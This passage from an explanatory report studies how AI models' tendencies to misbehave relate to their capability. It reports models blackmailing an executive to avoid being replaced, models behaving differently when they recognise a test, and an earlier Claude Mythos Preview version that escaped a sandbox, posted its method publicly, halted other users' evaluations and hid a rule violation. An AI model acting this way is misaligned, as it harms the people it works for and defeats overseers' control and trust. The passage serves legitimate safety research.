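| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% |

GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick all came out in April 2025, but only GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in most runs. The blackmail rate showed no steady trend across successive versions of Claude Sonnet. It was 86%, 87%, 65% and then 79%, so extrapolating from the first two versions would have overestimated the third.

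Capability may still explain some of the low rates. To blackmail the executive, a model has to connect an email about the affair with one about its replacement, and a model that missed the connection would look well behaved. The rates also depend heavily on the wording. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate to 12%, so its result in the main test doesn't mean it would never blackmail anyone. When the emails contained neither a threat to replace the model nor a conflict over goals, none of the models misbehaved.

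### Separating capability from training

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of capability. A newer model is usually more capable than an older one, but its developers have also changed its data, fine-tuning and safety training. Suppose one company makes large models and does little to train them to be honest, while another makes small models and works hard on honesty. Size and honesty will be negatively correlated even if size has no effect on honesty. Testing more models from the same two companies wouldn't help, because each company would train them the same way as before. MASK tested 27 models, but they came from only five families.

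Comparing different sizes of one model family gives better evidence about the effect of capability, as long as the developer trained them in the same way. Hägele and colleagues did this with Qwen3. Comparing models before fine-tuning also removes differences in fine-tuning, so the results on sycophancy are among the better evidence that capability itself affects a tendency. Researchers can also hold a model's size constant and change only its training. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, which reduced its political bias even in situations outside the training examples. In experiments on emergent misalignment, fine-tuning made models behave worse but had little effect on what they knew.

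More capable models may also be better at recognising tests, which would make changes in their tendencies harder to measure. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude to judge whether its situation was real before acting, and it misbehaved less often when it stated that it was in a test. If later models recognise tests more often, their measured rates of misbehaviour could fall while their behaviour elsewhere stays the same. The same effect could hide a real increase, so there may be one even though PropensityBench found no clear relation between capability and harmful choices.

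A forecaster can use a correlation without knowing its cause, but the cause affects how long the trend will last. If sycophancy has grown because developers keep training on the same kinds of ratings, the trend will stop when they change the ratings. If it has grown because larger models are better at working out what people think, the trend may continue.

### The same tendency in a more capable model

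Greater capability can change what a model does even when its tendencies stay the same. The expected number of harmful incidents is roughly

incidents = number of tasks × chance of trying × chance of success

Suppose an older model tries to get round a security restriction in 2% of tasks and succeeds in 1% of those attempts. The expected number of successful break-ins over 1,000 tasks is 0.2, so its users will probably see none. A newer model tries in only 1% of tasks but succeeds half the time, and because it is so useful, people give it 10,000 tasks. The expected number is now 50. People who counted only successful break-ins would conclude that the newer model was much more inclined to attempt them, even though it tries half as often per task.

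Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a published report on the model's tests) that the model was the best-aligned it had released, by a significant margin, on nearly everything it could measure, but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire her for harder climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, it often works in ways users find harder to follow, and people supervise it less because it usually does well.

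The card reports several incidents with earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secure computer and contact the researcher running the test. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it stopped every user's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, it broke a rule and tried to hide this.

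Anthropic is fairly confident that these versions were using unacceptable means to finish the tasks people had given them, not pursuing a hidden goal. This resembles the reward hacking that Steinhardt predicted, and Anthropic saw loosely similar behaviour in training. Further training seems to have helped, since Anthropic saw none of the severe incidents with the final version, though it still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake. The earlier and final versions are more comparable than two generations of model, and they suggest that a developer can improve a tendency without first making the model less capable.

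Anthropic did not know how risky the earlier versions were when it began using them internally. The incidents occurred in long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic had trouble imitating in its automated tests. In tests designed to isolate the model's tendencies, every version was rated less risky than other recent models. Those tests may have been right about how often the model would try something harmful, but Anthropic couldn't predict from the rate alone what would happen when a model with these skills did try. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly urges policymakers to ask what a very capable model will do when given a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced constraints.

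Capability also affects whether a model appears to obey a restriction in a test. A model that tries to open a forbidden file and fails has stayed within its limits only because it couldn't get past the restriction, and a more capable successor may be able to. Testers who record failed attempts as well as successful ones can detect this tendency before a model is capable enough to succeed.
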